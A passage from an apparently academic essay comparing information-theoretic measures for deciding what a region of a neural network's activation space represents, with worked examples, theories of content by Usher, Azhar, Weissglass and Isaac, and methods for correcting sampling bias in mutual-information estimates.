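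The framework also leaves the bee example unresolved. With the numbers in the table, the predator's state removes about 10 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an insect is a bee, but 14 per cent of that about whether it is a dronefly. An experimenter could trigger the state and show that it makes the predator back away, but the predator backs away from both insects, so the experiment would not show which of them the state represents. The reason to choose bees is that only bees sting, and none of the four criteria measures what the predator gains by avoiding them.

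## How the choice of measure changes the attributed class

Even if informational theorists are right that statistical dependence determines what a region represents, they still need to choose a measure of that dependence. The posterior, the likelihood, pointwise mutual information and the contribution all come from the same counts, but they can be highest for different classes.

### One region, three answers

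The following example is hypothetical and does not come from the literature. A network receives 1,000 inputs from three classes, and its activation space has two regions, R and Q.

| Class | Inputs | In R | In Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 240 | 360 |
| B | 300 | 190 | 110 |
| C | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

For region R, the four measures have these values:

| Class | Posterior | Likelihood | Pointwise mutual information (bits) | Contribution (bits) |
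|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.48** | 0.40 | −0.322 | −0.077 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.63 | +0.341 | **+0.065** |
| C | 0.14 | **0.70** | **+0.485** | +0.034 |

Class A has the highest posterior, class B has the highest contribution, and class C has the highest likelihood and pointwise mutual information. For a single region, the likelihood and pointwise mutual information always rank the classes in the same order.

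Each measure suits a different question. A has the highest posterior, so it is the best guess for the class of an input in R. But A is less common in R than among all inputs, so an input's being in R is evidence against A. C has the highest pointwise mutual information because learning that an input is in R raises the probability of C by 40 per cent (from 0.10 to 0.14) and that of B by only 27 per cent. The contribution also depends on the number of inputs. B's pointwise mutual information is only 70 per cent of C's, but R contains 190 Bs and 70 Cs, so B contributes almost twice as much.

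The choice of measure affects how often the network counts as misrepresenting its inputs. If R represents A, 260 of its 500 activations are errors. If R represents B, 310 are errors, and if it represents C, 430 are.

R represents C under Usher's two conditions. A C is more likely than an A or a B to activate R (the rival-causes condition), and the probability of a C is higher given R, at 0.14, than given Q, at 0.06 (the rival-states condition). B meets only the rival-states condition, and A meets neither. In region Q, all four measures are highest for A, and A also meets both of Usher's conditions. So nothing in this network represents B on Usher's theory, and nothing represents C on Azhar's rule. If the posterior determined content, both regions would represent A.

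Azhar's method assumes at least as many regions as classes, so suppose Q is split into two regions. Q1 receives 50 As, 20 Bs and 30 Cs, and Q2 receives the other 310 As and 90 Bs. On Azhar's rule, R still represents B because its counts have not changed, while Q1 represents C and Q2 represents A. On Usher's theory, R now represents nothing. C is still the class most likely to activate R, but a C is more probable given Q1 (0.30) than given R (0.14). Usher's conditions can therefore change what R represents when only the borders between other regions change.

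All these answers depend on a weak statistical relationship. The mutual information between the three classes and the regions R and Q is 0.045 bits, or 3.5 per cent of the 1.295 bits of uncertainty about the class. Knowing the region doesn't improve one's best guess, because A is the most common class in both regions. Guessing A every time is right 600 times in 1,000.

None of the measures requires the relationship to be strong. If R received 299 As, 151 Bs and 50 Cs, it would have just one more B and one fewer A than if it matched the overall mix. The mutual information would be about 0.00001 bits, but R would still represent B according to both the contribution and the pointwise mutual information. With real data, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

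### When the measures must agree

If all classes are equally frequent, the four measures are always highest for the same class. Let there be K classes, each with probability 1/K, and let q be the posterior of one of them in region r. Then

likelihood = K p(r) q

pointwise mutual information = log₂(Kq)

contribution = p(r) q log₂(Kq)

The likelihood and pointwise mutual information both rise with q, so they are highest for the class with the highest posterior. That class also makes the largest contribution, even though the contribution does not always rise with q. The K posteriors add up to 1, so the highest is at least 1/K. Classes with posteriors below 1/K contribute zero or less, and above 1/K the contribution rises with q because both of its factors, q and log₂(Kq), increase. If every posterior is exactly 1/K, all the classes tie on every measure.

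The measures can still rank the other classes differently. Suppose three equally frequent classes make up 90, 10 and 0 per cent of a region. The class with 10 per cent makes a negative contribution, so it ranks below the absent class, which contributes zero.

The other result is that the two measures always agree when there are two classes, whatever their frequencies. Only the class that is more common in the region than overall can make a positive contribution, as with Azhar's ten inputs, and only that class can have positive pointwise mutual information.

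So an example with two classes, such as Azhar's network with ten inputs, cannot show whether content depends on pointwise mutual information or on the contribution. It can distinguish both from the posterior, as in the earlier example of a region that represents dogs although two-thirds of its inputs are wolves. The two measures can attribute different classes only if at least two classes are more common in the region than overall, which requires at least three classes.

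*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), an early comparison on large networks, found that using mutual information instead of correlation to match neurons made little difference. The researchers trained four image classifiers based on AlexNet, with the same architecture but different random starting weights. All four reached almost the same accuracy. To find out whether the networks had learned the same features, the researchers matched each neuron in one network with a neuron in another, using the correlation between their activations. They then repeated the matching with mutual information, in case correlation had missed some kinds of dependence. In the first convolutional layer, for example, seven of the eight best-matched pairs did not change.

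This is what one would expect if most of the relationships between neurons were roughly linear. If two variables jointly follow a Gaussian distribution and have correlation ρ, their mutual information is

I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.9 then gives 1.20 bits and a correlation of 0.3 gives 0.07 bits, so correlation and mutual information rank positively correlated pairs in the same order. They can differ when a relationship is curved or a correlation is negative. Li and colleagues compared neurons with neurons, using averages over all their values, so their result does not show that pointwise mutual information and the contribution are interchangeable when assigning a class to a region.

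### Changing how often each class occurs

Suppose the classes occur in different proportions, but the network's weights stay the same and 40 per cent of As, 63 per cent of Bs and 70 per cent of Cs still activate R. The table shows which class is highest on each measure.

| Frequencies of A, B and C | Posterior | Contribution | Pointwise mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | A | B | C |
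| 60%, 10%, 30% | A | C | C |
| 20%, 70%, 10% | B | B | C |
| One third each | C | C | C |

Pointwise mutual information is always highest for C, because it ranks classes by their likelihoods, which have not changed. The posterior can be highest for any class that is common enough.

The class with the largest contribution can also change with the class frequencies, but only between B and C. The probability of R is the average of the three likelihoods, weighted by those frequencies. A has the lowest likelihood, which cannot exceed this average, so its contribution to R is never positive. If A stays at 60 per cent of the inputs, the largest contribution switches from B to C when C makes up between 15 and 16 per cent.

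This makes Azhar's rule sensitive to the choice of test data. Researchers often test classifiers on the same number of examples from each class. On such a test set, all four measures would assign C to R, so a researcher would not see that they can disagree. With the same network and the frequencies in the original example, Azhar's rule would assign B. The network's normal inputs might determine the right frequencies, but a network may have no normal inputs apart from those its users happen to give it.

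*A statistical referential theory of content* claims in its abstract that Usher's scheme can deal with statistical biases, and this is true for the network with regions R and Q. C always meets the rival-causes condition because the likelihoods are fixed. C's likelihood is also higher than the average, so C is more common in R than overall and must be less common in Q, which satisfies the rival-states condition. This argument fails with three or more regions because the rival-states condition compares posteriors, which depend on the frequencies.

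### Changing the list of classes

A different list of classes can also change the result. The table below adds every disjunction of A, B and C as a candidate for what R represents, using the original frequencies.

| Candidate | Frequency | Posterior | Pointwise mutual information (bits) | Contribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.48 | −0.322 | −0.077 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.38 | +0.341 | +0.065 |
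| C | 0.10 | 0.14 | **+0.485** | +0.034 |
| A or B | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.066 | −0.028 |
| A or C | 0.70 | 0.62 | −0.175 | −0.054 |
| B or C | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.379 | **+0.098** |
| A, B or C | 1.00 | **1.00** | 0 | 0 |

The posterior is highest for "A, B or C", which is true of every input. The contribution is highest for "B or C", at 0.098 bits compared with 0.065 for B alone. Merging B and C combines their inputs in R, and the merged class has a pointwise value close to that of each class because the two values are similar.

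Azhar's solution to the disjunction problem therefore depends on his restriction to non-overlapping classes, because the contribution is higher for the disjunction here. If the list of classes is A, B and C, region R represents B, and the 70 Cs that activate it are errors. Replacing B and C with the single class "B or C" means that R represents "B or C" and the same 70 activations are correct, even though the network and its inputs are unchanged.

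Merging classes can also lower the contribution. Suppose a region receives a tenth of all inputs. One class makes up 1 per cent of all inputs and 10 per cent of the region, so it contributes 0.033 bits. Another makes up 50 per cent of all inputs and 51 per cent of the region. Merged, the two contribute only 0.016 bits, because the common class is barely more frequent in the region than elsewhere and dilutes the rare one.

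Pointwise mutual information is never higher for a disjunction than for its highest-scoring member, because it rises with the likelihood, and the likelihood for a disjunction is a weighted average of its members' likelihoods. The likelihood for "B or C" is 0.65, between 0.63 for B and 0.70 for C.

Pointwise mutual information favours narrow classes. Suppose that half of the Cs are large and half are small, and that 40 of the 50 large ones and 30 of the 50 small ones activate R. Large Cs have a likelihood of 0.80 and pointwise mutual information of 0.678 bits, so they replace C as the content of R. The narrowest class is a single input, and any input that activates R has a likelihood of 1 and pointwise mutual information of 1 bit, the highest value possible for this region. If single inputs counted as classes, 500 of them would tie. A class's contribution to mutual information does not favour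 very narrow classes in this way, because a single input contributes only 0.001 bits.

If any set of inputs counted as a class, the class of all inputs that activate R would score highest or tie for highest on all four measures. Its posterior and likelihood are both 1, its pointwise mutual information is 1 bit, and its contribution is 0.5 bits. If R represented this class, it could never misrepresent any of the 1,000 inputs. Whichever of the four measures is used, we still need an independent reason to prefer some classes to others.

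### Greatest surprise reduction

A recent theory of content relies on a version of pointwise mutual information. Weissglass (2020), in *Greatest surprise reduction semantics*, proposes that a signal represents the event whose surprisal it reduces the most. The surprisal of an event e is −log₂ p(e), so an event with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and an event with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits. The change that a signal s makes is the relative surprise:

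relative surprise = −log₂ p(e|s) + log₂ p(e)

Relative surprise is pointwise mutual information with its sign reversed if p(e) is the overall frequency of the event. Weissglass takes p(e) to be the event's average probability across the signals in the system, which may differ from its overall frequency. The two are equal here because R and Q each receive half of the inputs. In this theory, the content of a signal is the event with the lowest relative surprise, provided that it is below zero. For region R, the content is C, with a relative surprise of −0.485 bits.

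The theory allows a signal to be wrong more often than it is right. Weissglass gives the example of signals sent in response to farm animals. One signal accompanies ducks more often than any other animal but means "chicken", because it raises the probability of a chicken by a larger proportion than that of a duck. Similarly, region R would represent C even though 86 per cent of its inputs are not Cs.

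The farm example also shows how Weissglass's theory handles the disjunction problem. One signal reduces the surprisal of "horse" by 1.43 bits but that of "horse or cow" by only 0.91, so it means "horse". A signal has a disjunctive content only when two or more events tie for the greatest reduction. On Usher's theory, by contrast, a tie between causes leaves a state with no content. The predator's state that bees and droneflies trigger equally often would mean "bee or dronefly" on Weissglass's theory.

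Exact ties are unlikely outside invented examples, so the theory adds a margin of error. Each event then has a range of values, and an event joins the content if its range falls within the leading event's range. Taken literally, this rule still requires an exact tie when the margins are equal, because two ranges of equal width can meet the condition only if they are identical. With a margin of 0.1 bits on either side, for example, the reduction would range from 0.385 to 0.585 bits for C and from 0.241 to 0.441 for B. These ranges overlap, but B's does not fall within C's. Requiring only an overlap would allow more disjunctions, but R would then mean "B or C", and its activations by Bs would no longer be errors.

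If p(e) were always the overall frequency of the event, the theory would give the same result as Usher's rival-causes condition, apart from ties. If p(e) is instead an average across signals, the two can differ. When Q is split into Q1 and Q2, the average probability of C across the three regions is 0.147. The probability of C in R is 0.14, so R now makes a C slightly more surprising. R therefore represents B, whose surprisal it reduces by 0.50 bits, although C is still the class most likely to activate it. On Usher's theory, R has no content after the same split.

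Weissglass also applies the theory to predictive coding, a model of the brain in which signals carry corrections to the brain's own predictions. Here p(e) is the event's predicted probability. Using this probability can change a state's content even when its posteriors stay the same. Suppose the system had predicted A, B and C with probabilities of 0.60, 0.28 and 0.12, and the posteriors after the signal were those of region R. Surprisal would fall most for B, by 0.44 bits, compared with 0.22 for C, so the signal would mean B.

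The theory does not determine which events are candidates. Someone has to divide the possible states of the world into events before calculating any probabilities, and the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the partition problem. If the only events were A and "B or C", R would mean "B or C". Weissglass accepts that the theory has this problem, and adds that it also arises for the choice of signals and actions. Weissglass replies that a theory of content should not be expected to supply the events, just as probability theory is not expected to list the possible outcomes of an experiment. Weissglass suggests that the answer will come from how the system came to be organized, including its evolution and the benefits of responding to different events.

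This reply is reasonable as a division of labour, but it weakens the claim to have solved the disjunction problem. The theory explains why a state means "dog" and not "dog or wolf" when dogs and wolves are already listed as separate events. Why they should be listed separately is the partition problem, and the suggested answer is close to the functional theories that informational theorists hoped to avoid.

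### How informative a region is

The measures so far compare classes. Neuroscientists have a related problem, which is to find out how much information a single response carries about the whole set of stimuli. DeWeese and Meister (1999), in *How to measure the information gained from one symbol*, compared two answers. In the terms used here, they are

specific information = H(X) − H(X|r)

specific surprise = Σ p(x|r) log₂ [ p(x|r) / p(x) ]

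Specific information is the fall in entropy from learning that an input is in region r. Specific surprise is the average pointwise mutual information of the inputs in the region. Averaging either measure over all regions, weighted by probability, gives the mutual information.

| Region | Specific information (bits) | Specific surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| R | −0.140 | 0.043 |
| Q | +0.230 | 0.047 |
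| Average | 0.045 | 0.045 |

R has negative specific information, because learning that an input is in R increases uncertainty about its class. The classes make up 60, 30 and 10 per cent of all inputs but a more even 48, 38 and 14 per cent of those in R. *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task* describes the same effect in models of neurons. When a few stimuli are very common, weak evidence for a rare one makes the probabilities more even, which raises entropy even though the evidence points towards the correct stimulus.

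Specific surprise is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is never negative. It was the measure in common use when DeWeese and Meister wrote, but they objected that it is not additive over successive observations. Suppose one first learns that an input is in R, and then that it is in R1, a part of R that contains 10 As, 80 Bs and 10 Cs.

| Step | Specific information (bits) | Specific surprise (bits) |
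|---|---|---|
| From all inputs to R | −0.140 | 0.043 |
| From R to R1 | +0.514 | 0.584 |
| Sum of the two steps | 0.374 | 0.627 |
| From all inputs directly to R1 | 0.374 | 0.874 |

Specific information gives the same total whether one learns the location in one step or two, because the entropy after the first step cancels out. Specific surprise gives different totals. DeWeese and Meister proved that specific information is the only measure of this kind that is additive, and illustrated the difference with recordings from a motion-sensitive neuron in the primate cortex.

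A measure therefore cannot have both properties. Bezzi (2018), in *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, notes that specific surprise is the only way of dividing up mutual information that never gives a negative value. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) reports the proof of this and uses specific surprise to study how several variables share information about another.

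Neither measure assigns a class to a region, since each gives one number for the region as a whole. But they add information that the contributions leave out. Although R represents B on Azhar's rule, activating R raises the entropy of the input's class, which makes the class less certain.

Conversely, one can ask which class the regions carry the most information about. Three of the measures that Bezzi reviews can be applied to the example. Specific surprise compares how a class's members are divided between R and Q with how all inputs are divided. A measure that Butts introduced in 2003 averages the specific information of the regions where the class's members fall. Bezzi and colleagues proposed using the mutual information that remains when all the other classes are treated as one.

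| Measure (bits) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific surprise of the class | 0.029 | 0.052 | **0.119** |
| Butts's measure | **0.082** | −0.005 | −0.029 |
| The class against all others | **0.044** | 0.022 | 0.013 |

C has the highest specific surprise, because its members are divided most unevenly between the regions. But it has the lowest value on Butts's measure, because 70 per cent of its members are in R, where the class is harder to guess. A has the highest value on the other two measures, partly because it is the most common class.

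Disagreements of this kind also occur in models of real neurons. Bezzi considers a place cell, a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when an animal is in a particular location. In an idealized track with six positions, the cell fires at an average of 20 spikes per second in one position, with some variation, and is silent in the other five. Three of the four measures compared support the obvious interpretation that the cell carries information about the position where it fires. The fourth is the amount by which learning the position reduces the entropy of the cell's response. Because the response varies more where the cell fires than elsewhere, this measure can be negative there, and it makes that position the least informative.

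The level of noise can matter as much as the choice of measure. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) describes work by Butts and Goldman on a model neuron that responds to orientation. The stimuli the neuron encoded best changed with the noise in its responses. Bezzi concludes that no single measure is correct, and that researchers should choose one according to the aspect of neural coding they want to study. Experimenters can easily accept this, but it is harder to accept in a theory of content, because a region would then represent different things depending on what a researcher wanted to know.

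### Keeping the whole profile

Another response is to stop looking for a single class. In a 2010 book on signalling, Brian Skyrms proposed that the informational content of a signal is the full list of changes it makes to the probabilities of states of the world. Isaac (2017), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, defends a general version of this view and calls the list an s-vector. Each entry is the pointwise mutual information between the signal and one possible event. For the two regions in the example, the entries for A, B and C are

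R: (−0.322, +0.341, +0.485)

Q: (+0.263, −0.447, −0.737)

R's content is therefore that A has become less probable, B more probable, and C even more probable. Isaac traces this use of the logarithm to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma code, in which Turing aimed to measure how strongly evidence supported one interpretation of a message over others.

A profile avoids some of the problems with choosing a single class. B remains part of the content of R even though C has a slightly higher value, and a small change in frequencies changes the profile slightly instead of switching the region from one class to another. Profiles can also be more or less alike, so two regions can be close in meaning without having the same content. The profiles of R and Q point in almost opposite directions, so on Isaac's account the two regions are close to antonyms.

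One objection is that pointwise mutual information is symmetric. Its value for dogs and a region is the same in both directions, but the region is supposed to represent dogs, not the reverse. Isaac replies that the content of a signal is a change in probabilities, not another event. The relation has a direction because a change in probabilities is not itself a signal and has no content. On this view, any event that correlates with others still has content. Isaac accepts this for natural signs such as smoke, and thinks that what counts as a sign and what counts as signified depend on how organisms use them.

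Peter Godfrey-Smith has explored the possibility that the content is the set of posteriors rather than the profile. For R, the posteriors are (0.48, 0.38, 0.14). One can convert either list into the other using the class frequencies, but the posteriors give the probability of each class given the signal, while the profile shows how the signal changes those probabilities. Skyrms supports the profile by pointing to its connection with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which some theories of inference use to update probabilities. The divergence for R is the average of the entries in its profile, weighted by the posteriors, and equals its specific surprise of 0.043 bits. Isaac observes that this average removes the particular content and leaves only an amount.

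Some evidence also comes from language. Bullinaria and Levy tried to capture aspects of a word's meaning from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. They compared many ways of representing these co-occurrence statistics on tasks such as choosing the closest synonym. Isaac reports that lists of pointwise mutual information values performed worst, but the same lists performed best when every negative value was replaced by zero. He attributes this to the limited amount of text. If two words never occur together in a sample, their pointwise mutual information is minus infinity, even if they would occasionally occur together in a larger sample.

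Isaac still counts the result as support for s-vectors, because posteriors did not perform as well under any measure of distance. But the successful version omits information that the theory includes. For R it would be (0, 0.341, 0.485), which no longer shows that A has become less probable. The tasks also tested whether words with similar meanings had similar lists, not whether a list can be true or false of a particular situation.

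The main difficulty for the proposal as a theory of representation is that no single input can make a profile false. The profile of R gives only a lower probability of A for inputs in R, so it is still accurate when one of those inputs is an A. Isaac regards this as an advantage for natural signs. Smoke from damp grass can raise the probability of fire even if there is no fire, and the smoke is not mistaken. But a network that classifies an A as a C has made a mistake about that input, even though the profile of R is still accurate.

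Skyrms derives a proposition from a profile by including every state that the signal does not rule out. In the example, all three classes activate R, so the proposition would be "A, B or C", which is true of every input. Weissglass objects more generally that a signal cannot rule out an event it sometimes occurs with, so it can never misrepresent that event.

Birch's proposed repair is to give a signal the content it would have in the nearest system where each signal corresponded perfectly to one event. Weissglass objects that there is no agreed meaning of "nearest". The class attributed to R depends on which distance is used. One simple distance, which is not Birch's, is the number of inputs that would have to move into or out of R for it to receive every member of one class and nothing else. This number is 620 for A, 420 for B and 460 for C, so R would represent B. Counting only the class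 members missing from R gives 360, 110 and 30, so R would represent C.

Isaac suggests a more limited kind of error, which can arise when probabilities change. Suppose R acquired its profile when B made up 30 per cent of the inputs and C 10 per cent, and these frequencies were later reversed. The correct profile would then be (−0.360, +0.303, +0.447), and the old one would exaggerate the evidence for B and C. A region can therefore misrepresent the statistics of its environment, though this does not make R's response to any particular A an error. Isaac leaves a full account of error to future work.

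## Estimating information for a fixed set of regions

The examples so far have treated counts of inputs as true probabilities. In practice, a researcher has only a sample of the inputs a network could receive. The usual method, called the plug-in estimate, uses observed frequencies in place of the true probabilities. This estimate is usually too high, and the error grows with the number of regions.

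### Why the plug-in estimate is too high

Suppose a network's regions have nothing to do with its input classes, so that any photograph, of a dog or a wolf, is equally likely to land in region A or region B. The true mutual information is zero. If a researcher tests the network on two dogs and two wolves, there are 16 equally likely outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Plug-in estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
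| A receives as many dogs as wolves | 6/16 | 0 |
| The numbers in A differ by one | 8/16 | 0.311 |
| Both dogs in one region, both wolves in the other | 2/16 | 1 |

The average estimate is 0.28 bits. Mutual information cannot be negative, so no underestimates cancel the overestimates. *Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples* (2019) notes that independent variables may appear to be correlated, especially in small samples.

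The size of the error follows from the bias in plug-in entropy, which is too low on average. For example, ten tosses of a fair coin often don't give five heads and five tails, and any other split has lower entropy. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, shows that the shortfall equals the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities. For a variable with m possible values and a large number N of observations, this is about (m − 1)/(2N) nats, the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms.

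Mutual information is H(X) + H(R) − H(X,R). With K classes and M regions, the joint entropy has KM cells, so it has the largest shortfall, and it enters with a minus sign. The three errors combine as follows:

−(K − 1)/(2N) − (M − 1)/(2N) + (KM − 1)/(2N) = (K − 1)(M − 1)/(2N)

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) proves this result for large samples. Dividing the result by ln 2 converts it to bits. With 10 classes, 100 regions, 1,000 inputs and no true dependence, the formula gives an estimate of about 0.64 bits, compared with a maximum of 3.32 bits for a perfect set of regions. For the earlier table of three classes and two regions, the bias would be only 0.0014 bits.

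### When the formula fails

The formula assumes many inputs per cell of the table. The example with 100 regions has 1,000 inputs for 1,000 cells, which is too few. Paninski also gives an exact expression for the average plug-in entropy at any sample size. The table below uses it for 1,000 inputs, 10 classes and different numbers of regions, when class and region are independent and all cells are equally likely.

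| Regions | Bias from the formula (bits) | Actual average estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 6.49 | 2.59 |
| 10,000 | 64.9 | 3.23 |

The formula is slightly too low at 100 regions and far too high at 1,000, where it exceeds the maximum possible estimate.

It also fails when many cells are truly empty. If a classifier makes no errors, its 10 decision regions fill only 10 of the 100 cells, and the plug-in estimate equals the entropy of the observed class frequencies, which is about 0.0065 bits too low for 1,000 inputs. Paninski points out that plug-in information is therefore not always biased upwards, contrary to a common claim.

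### Finer regions

Decision regions are few, so this bias rarely matters for Azhar's own choice of borders. It does matter for linear regions, because fifty units that can each be on or off allow 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) patterns, more than any data set could cover. Once every input is alone in its region, the region identifies the input and therefore its class. The conditional entropy in the sample is then zero, and the estimate equals the class entropy, whatever the network has learned.

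*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) measured how quickly this happens. The researchers trained networks with three hidden layers of rectified linear units to recognize handwritten digits, after compressing each image to between 2 and 20 numbers. They then counted the on-off patterns that 10,000 test images produced across the three layers. With 20 input numbers, the results were:

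| Units per layer | Occupied regions per image |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.103 |
| 15 | 0.783 |
| 25 | 0.979 |
| 50 | 1.000 |

The ratio in the right-hand column is the occupancy. In the networks with 50 units per layer, almost every image had its own region. The researchers tried merging regions in which the network computed nearly the same linear function. With at least 10 input numbers and a fairly loose standard of similarity, merging lowered the estimate for 15 units per layer to between 0.27 and 0.43 bits below the class entropy. With 50 units per layer, the estimate stayed within 0.004 bits of the class entropy because almost every region had a different function. Merging also means choosing where to draw borders again, since the result depends on how similar two functions must be for their regions to be merged.

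### Rare classes

A reasonable estimate of the total can still hide unreliable attributions to single regions. Suppose that a class makes up 1 per cent of 1,000 inputs, and one of its ten members is alone in a region. Their pointwise mutual information is

log₂ [ 0.001 / (0.01 × 0.001) ] = 6.64 bits

When an input is alone in its region, the pointwise mutual information between its class and that region depends only on how rare the class is. Ranking pairs of classes and regions by this value would put this pair near the top on the evidence of one input, but the pair adds only 0.0066 bits to the mutual information because its weight is 0.001.

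The small weight limits the effect on the total, but not on the attribution. Azhar's rule compares contributions within one region, and here there is no other class to compare with the rare one. The rare class can contribute the most even when other classes are present. In a region with one member of the rare class and five members of a class that makes up half of all inputs, the rare class contributes 0.0041 bits and the common one 0.0037.

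This can easily happen by chance. If the ten rare inputs fall at random among 100 regions of ten inputs each, nine or ten regions will usually receive at least one. Suppose the other nine inputs in such a region are split five to four between two equally frequent classes. The rare class then contributes 0.0033 bits, the class with five inputs contributes almost nothing, and the class with four contributes a negative amount, so under the rule the region represents the rare class.

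### Correcting the estimate

The simplest remedy is to subtract the expected bias. The Miller–Madow correction sets M in the formula to the number of regions that received at least one input, then subtracts the result from the plug-in estimate. Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, calculated similar bias terms for neural recordings, and their simulations suggested that the terms were accurate under a broad range of conditions. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) typically applied their correction to its plug-in estimates.

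Another method, which does not need the formula for M, is to compute the estimate from all the data and again from random fractions of it. If the bias is proportional to 1/N, the estimates lie on a straight line when plotted against the inverse of the fraction. Extending the line to zero gives the estimate for unlimited data. For example, estimates of 1.10 bits from all the inputs and 1.20 bits from half of them would give a corrected value of 1.00 bits.

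No correction of this kind can replace missing data. The 2026 study of rectified linear networks compared four corrections, averaging its results over networks and layers with similar occupancy.

| Estimate (bits) | Occupancy below 0.05 | Occupancy above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 1.439 | 2.941 |
| Miller–Madow | 1.325 | −2.462 |
| Grassberger | 1.410 | 2.935 |
| Chao–Shen | 1.407 | 2.888 |
| Chao–Wang–Jost | 1.407 | 2.876 |

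The corrections are small at low occupancy, so the choice among them hardly matters. At high occupancy, Miller–Madow gives a negative value, which is impossible for mutual information. The other three stay within 0.07 bits of the class entropy, and these errors are harder to notice because the values look plausible. The errors remain because these methods correct H(R) and H(X,R) separately, and the two corrections nearly cancel when each input has its own region.

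Consistent results across training runs don't show that the estimate is accurate either. The plug-in estimate varied by 0.148 bits between runs at low occupancy and by 0.002 bits at high occupancy, so it varied least where it was least informative. Paninski proves more generally that if the number of regions grows in proportion to the number of inputs, the variance of the plug-in entropy estimate shrinks but its bias remains, even with unlimited data. By his formulas, when there are as many equally likely regions as inputs, the estimate is 0.83 bits too low, and it is still 0.37 bits too low after the Miller–Madow correction.

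The amount of data needed depends on the method. *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures* (2007) recommends a combination of procedures that Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues found unbiased with as few trials per stimulus as there are possible responses. With 10 classes as the stimuli and 100 regions as the responses, that would be 100 inputs per class, or 1,000 in all. But they developed the combination for spike trains, and the "shuffling" in its name is different from the label shuffling described next.

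### Shuffled labels

A researcher can also measure the bias directly by breaking the link between class and region:

1. Record the class and region of every input, and compute the plug-in estimate.
2. Reassign the class labels among the inputs at random, leaving the regions as they are.
3. Compute the estimate again, and repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Subtract the average shuffled value from the real one, and check how often a shuffled value is at least as high as the real one.

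*Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* used this method to test whether the size of a neuron's bursts carried information about rhythms in the brain's electrical field. The researchers shuffled each cell's burst sizes 100 times and took the average shuffled information as the bias. They counted a cell as informative only if its real value exceeded the highest shuffled value. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* simulated place cells whose true information was known. The uncorrected estimate was too high, and it and the shuffled value both fell as the sample grew.

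The average shuffled value is not always a good estimate of the bias. Shuffling the labels of a perfect classifier with 10 decision regions puts counts in cells whose true probability is zero, so the correction would subtract about 0.06 bits from an estimate that was already slightly low. If every input has its own region, each shuffle gives the same value as the real labels, and the corrected estimate is zero whether or not regions and labels are dependent.

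The same shuffles can test a single attribution by showing how often the winning class contributes as much by chance. In the example with regions of ten inputs, a given region contains a member of the rare class in about 10 per cent of shuffles, so finding one there is weak evidence. Even at a threshold of 1 per cent, a researcher who tests 100 regions should expect about one false positive.

A network can pass the test without having learned the classes. In a different control, the 2026 study retrained networks on randomly permuted labels and then measured information about the true labels. The task had seven classes of points on a plane: two interlocking half-moons, two concentric rings around them, and three round blobs outside the rings. For a network with 25 units in each of three layers, the measured information was 2.535 bits after normal training and 2.433 bits after training on permuted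 labels, although accuracy on the true labels fell from 99.5 to 15.9 per cent. Small regions of a plane carry information about any classes that occupy separate parts of it.

### Held-out inputs and resampling

Another error can arise when a network separates its training inputs because it has memorized them. A researcher who adjusts the borders of regions after seeing the classes can produce a similar effect. Fixing the weights and borders first, then counting only inputs withheld from both steps, guards against this. It does not remove the plug-in bias and can increase it, because the withheld sample is usually smaller. For two of its data sets, *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* compared estimates from the withheld fifth of the inputs with estimates from all of them. In the last hidden layer, the estimates differed by at most 0.031 bits.

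One can also check an attribution on held-out inputs by finding each region's winning class in one half of the inputs and testing whether the same class wins in the other half.

The bootstrap serves a similar purpose but uses the whole sample. From N inputs, one draws N at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. One then recounts the table, notes the winning class in each region, and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. *Invariant neural responses for sensory categories revealed by the time-varying information* used the bootstrap to estimate the error in information values from neurons. Here the useful result is the share of resamples in which each class wins. For region R in the earlier three-class table, a normal approximation suggests that B would contribute more than C in about 96 per cent of resamples with 1,000 inputs, but only about 70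 per cent with 100.

Resampling is misleading for regions with very few inputs. If a region contains a single input, about 37 per cent of resamples omit it, and its class is the most common in all the others. The attribution looks perfectly stable because resampling cannot add a class that was absent from the region in the original sample. A minimum number of inputs per region, or a fresh sample, is also necessary.

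### Large neural populations

Neuroscientists who record thousands of neurons face the same explosion of patterns. In October 2026, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, avoided it by assuming conditional independence: once the stimulus s is known, whether one neuron fires tells us nothing more about whether another does. The probability of a whole pattern is then a product over neurons:

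P(x|s) = P(x₁|s) × P(x₂|s) × … × P(x_N|s)

For 50 neurons and 32 stimuli, this requires 1,600 firing probabilities instead of more than 10¹⁶ pattern probabilities. The researchers estimated each neuron's firing probabilities from the recordings, then drew 10,000 random stimulus-response pairs from the fitted model. They averaged log [P(x|s)/P(x)] over these pairs to obtain the mutual information.

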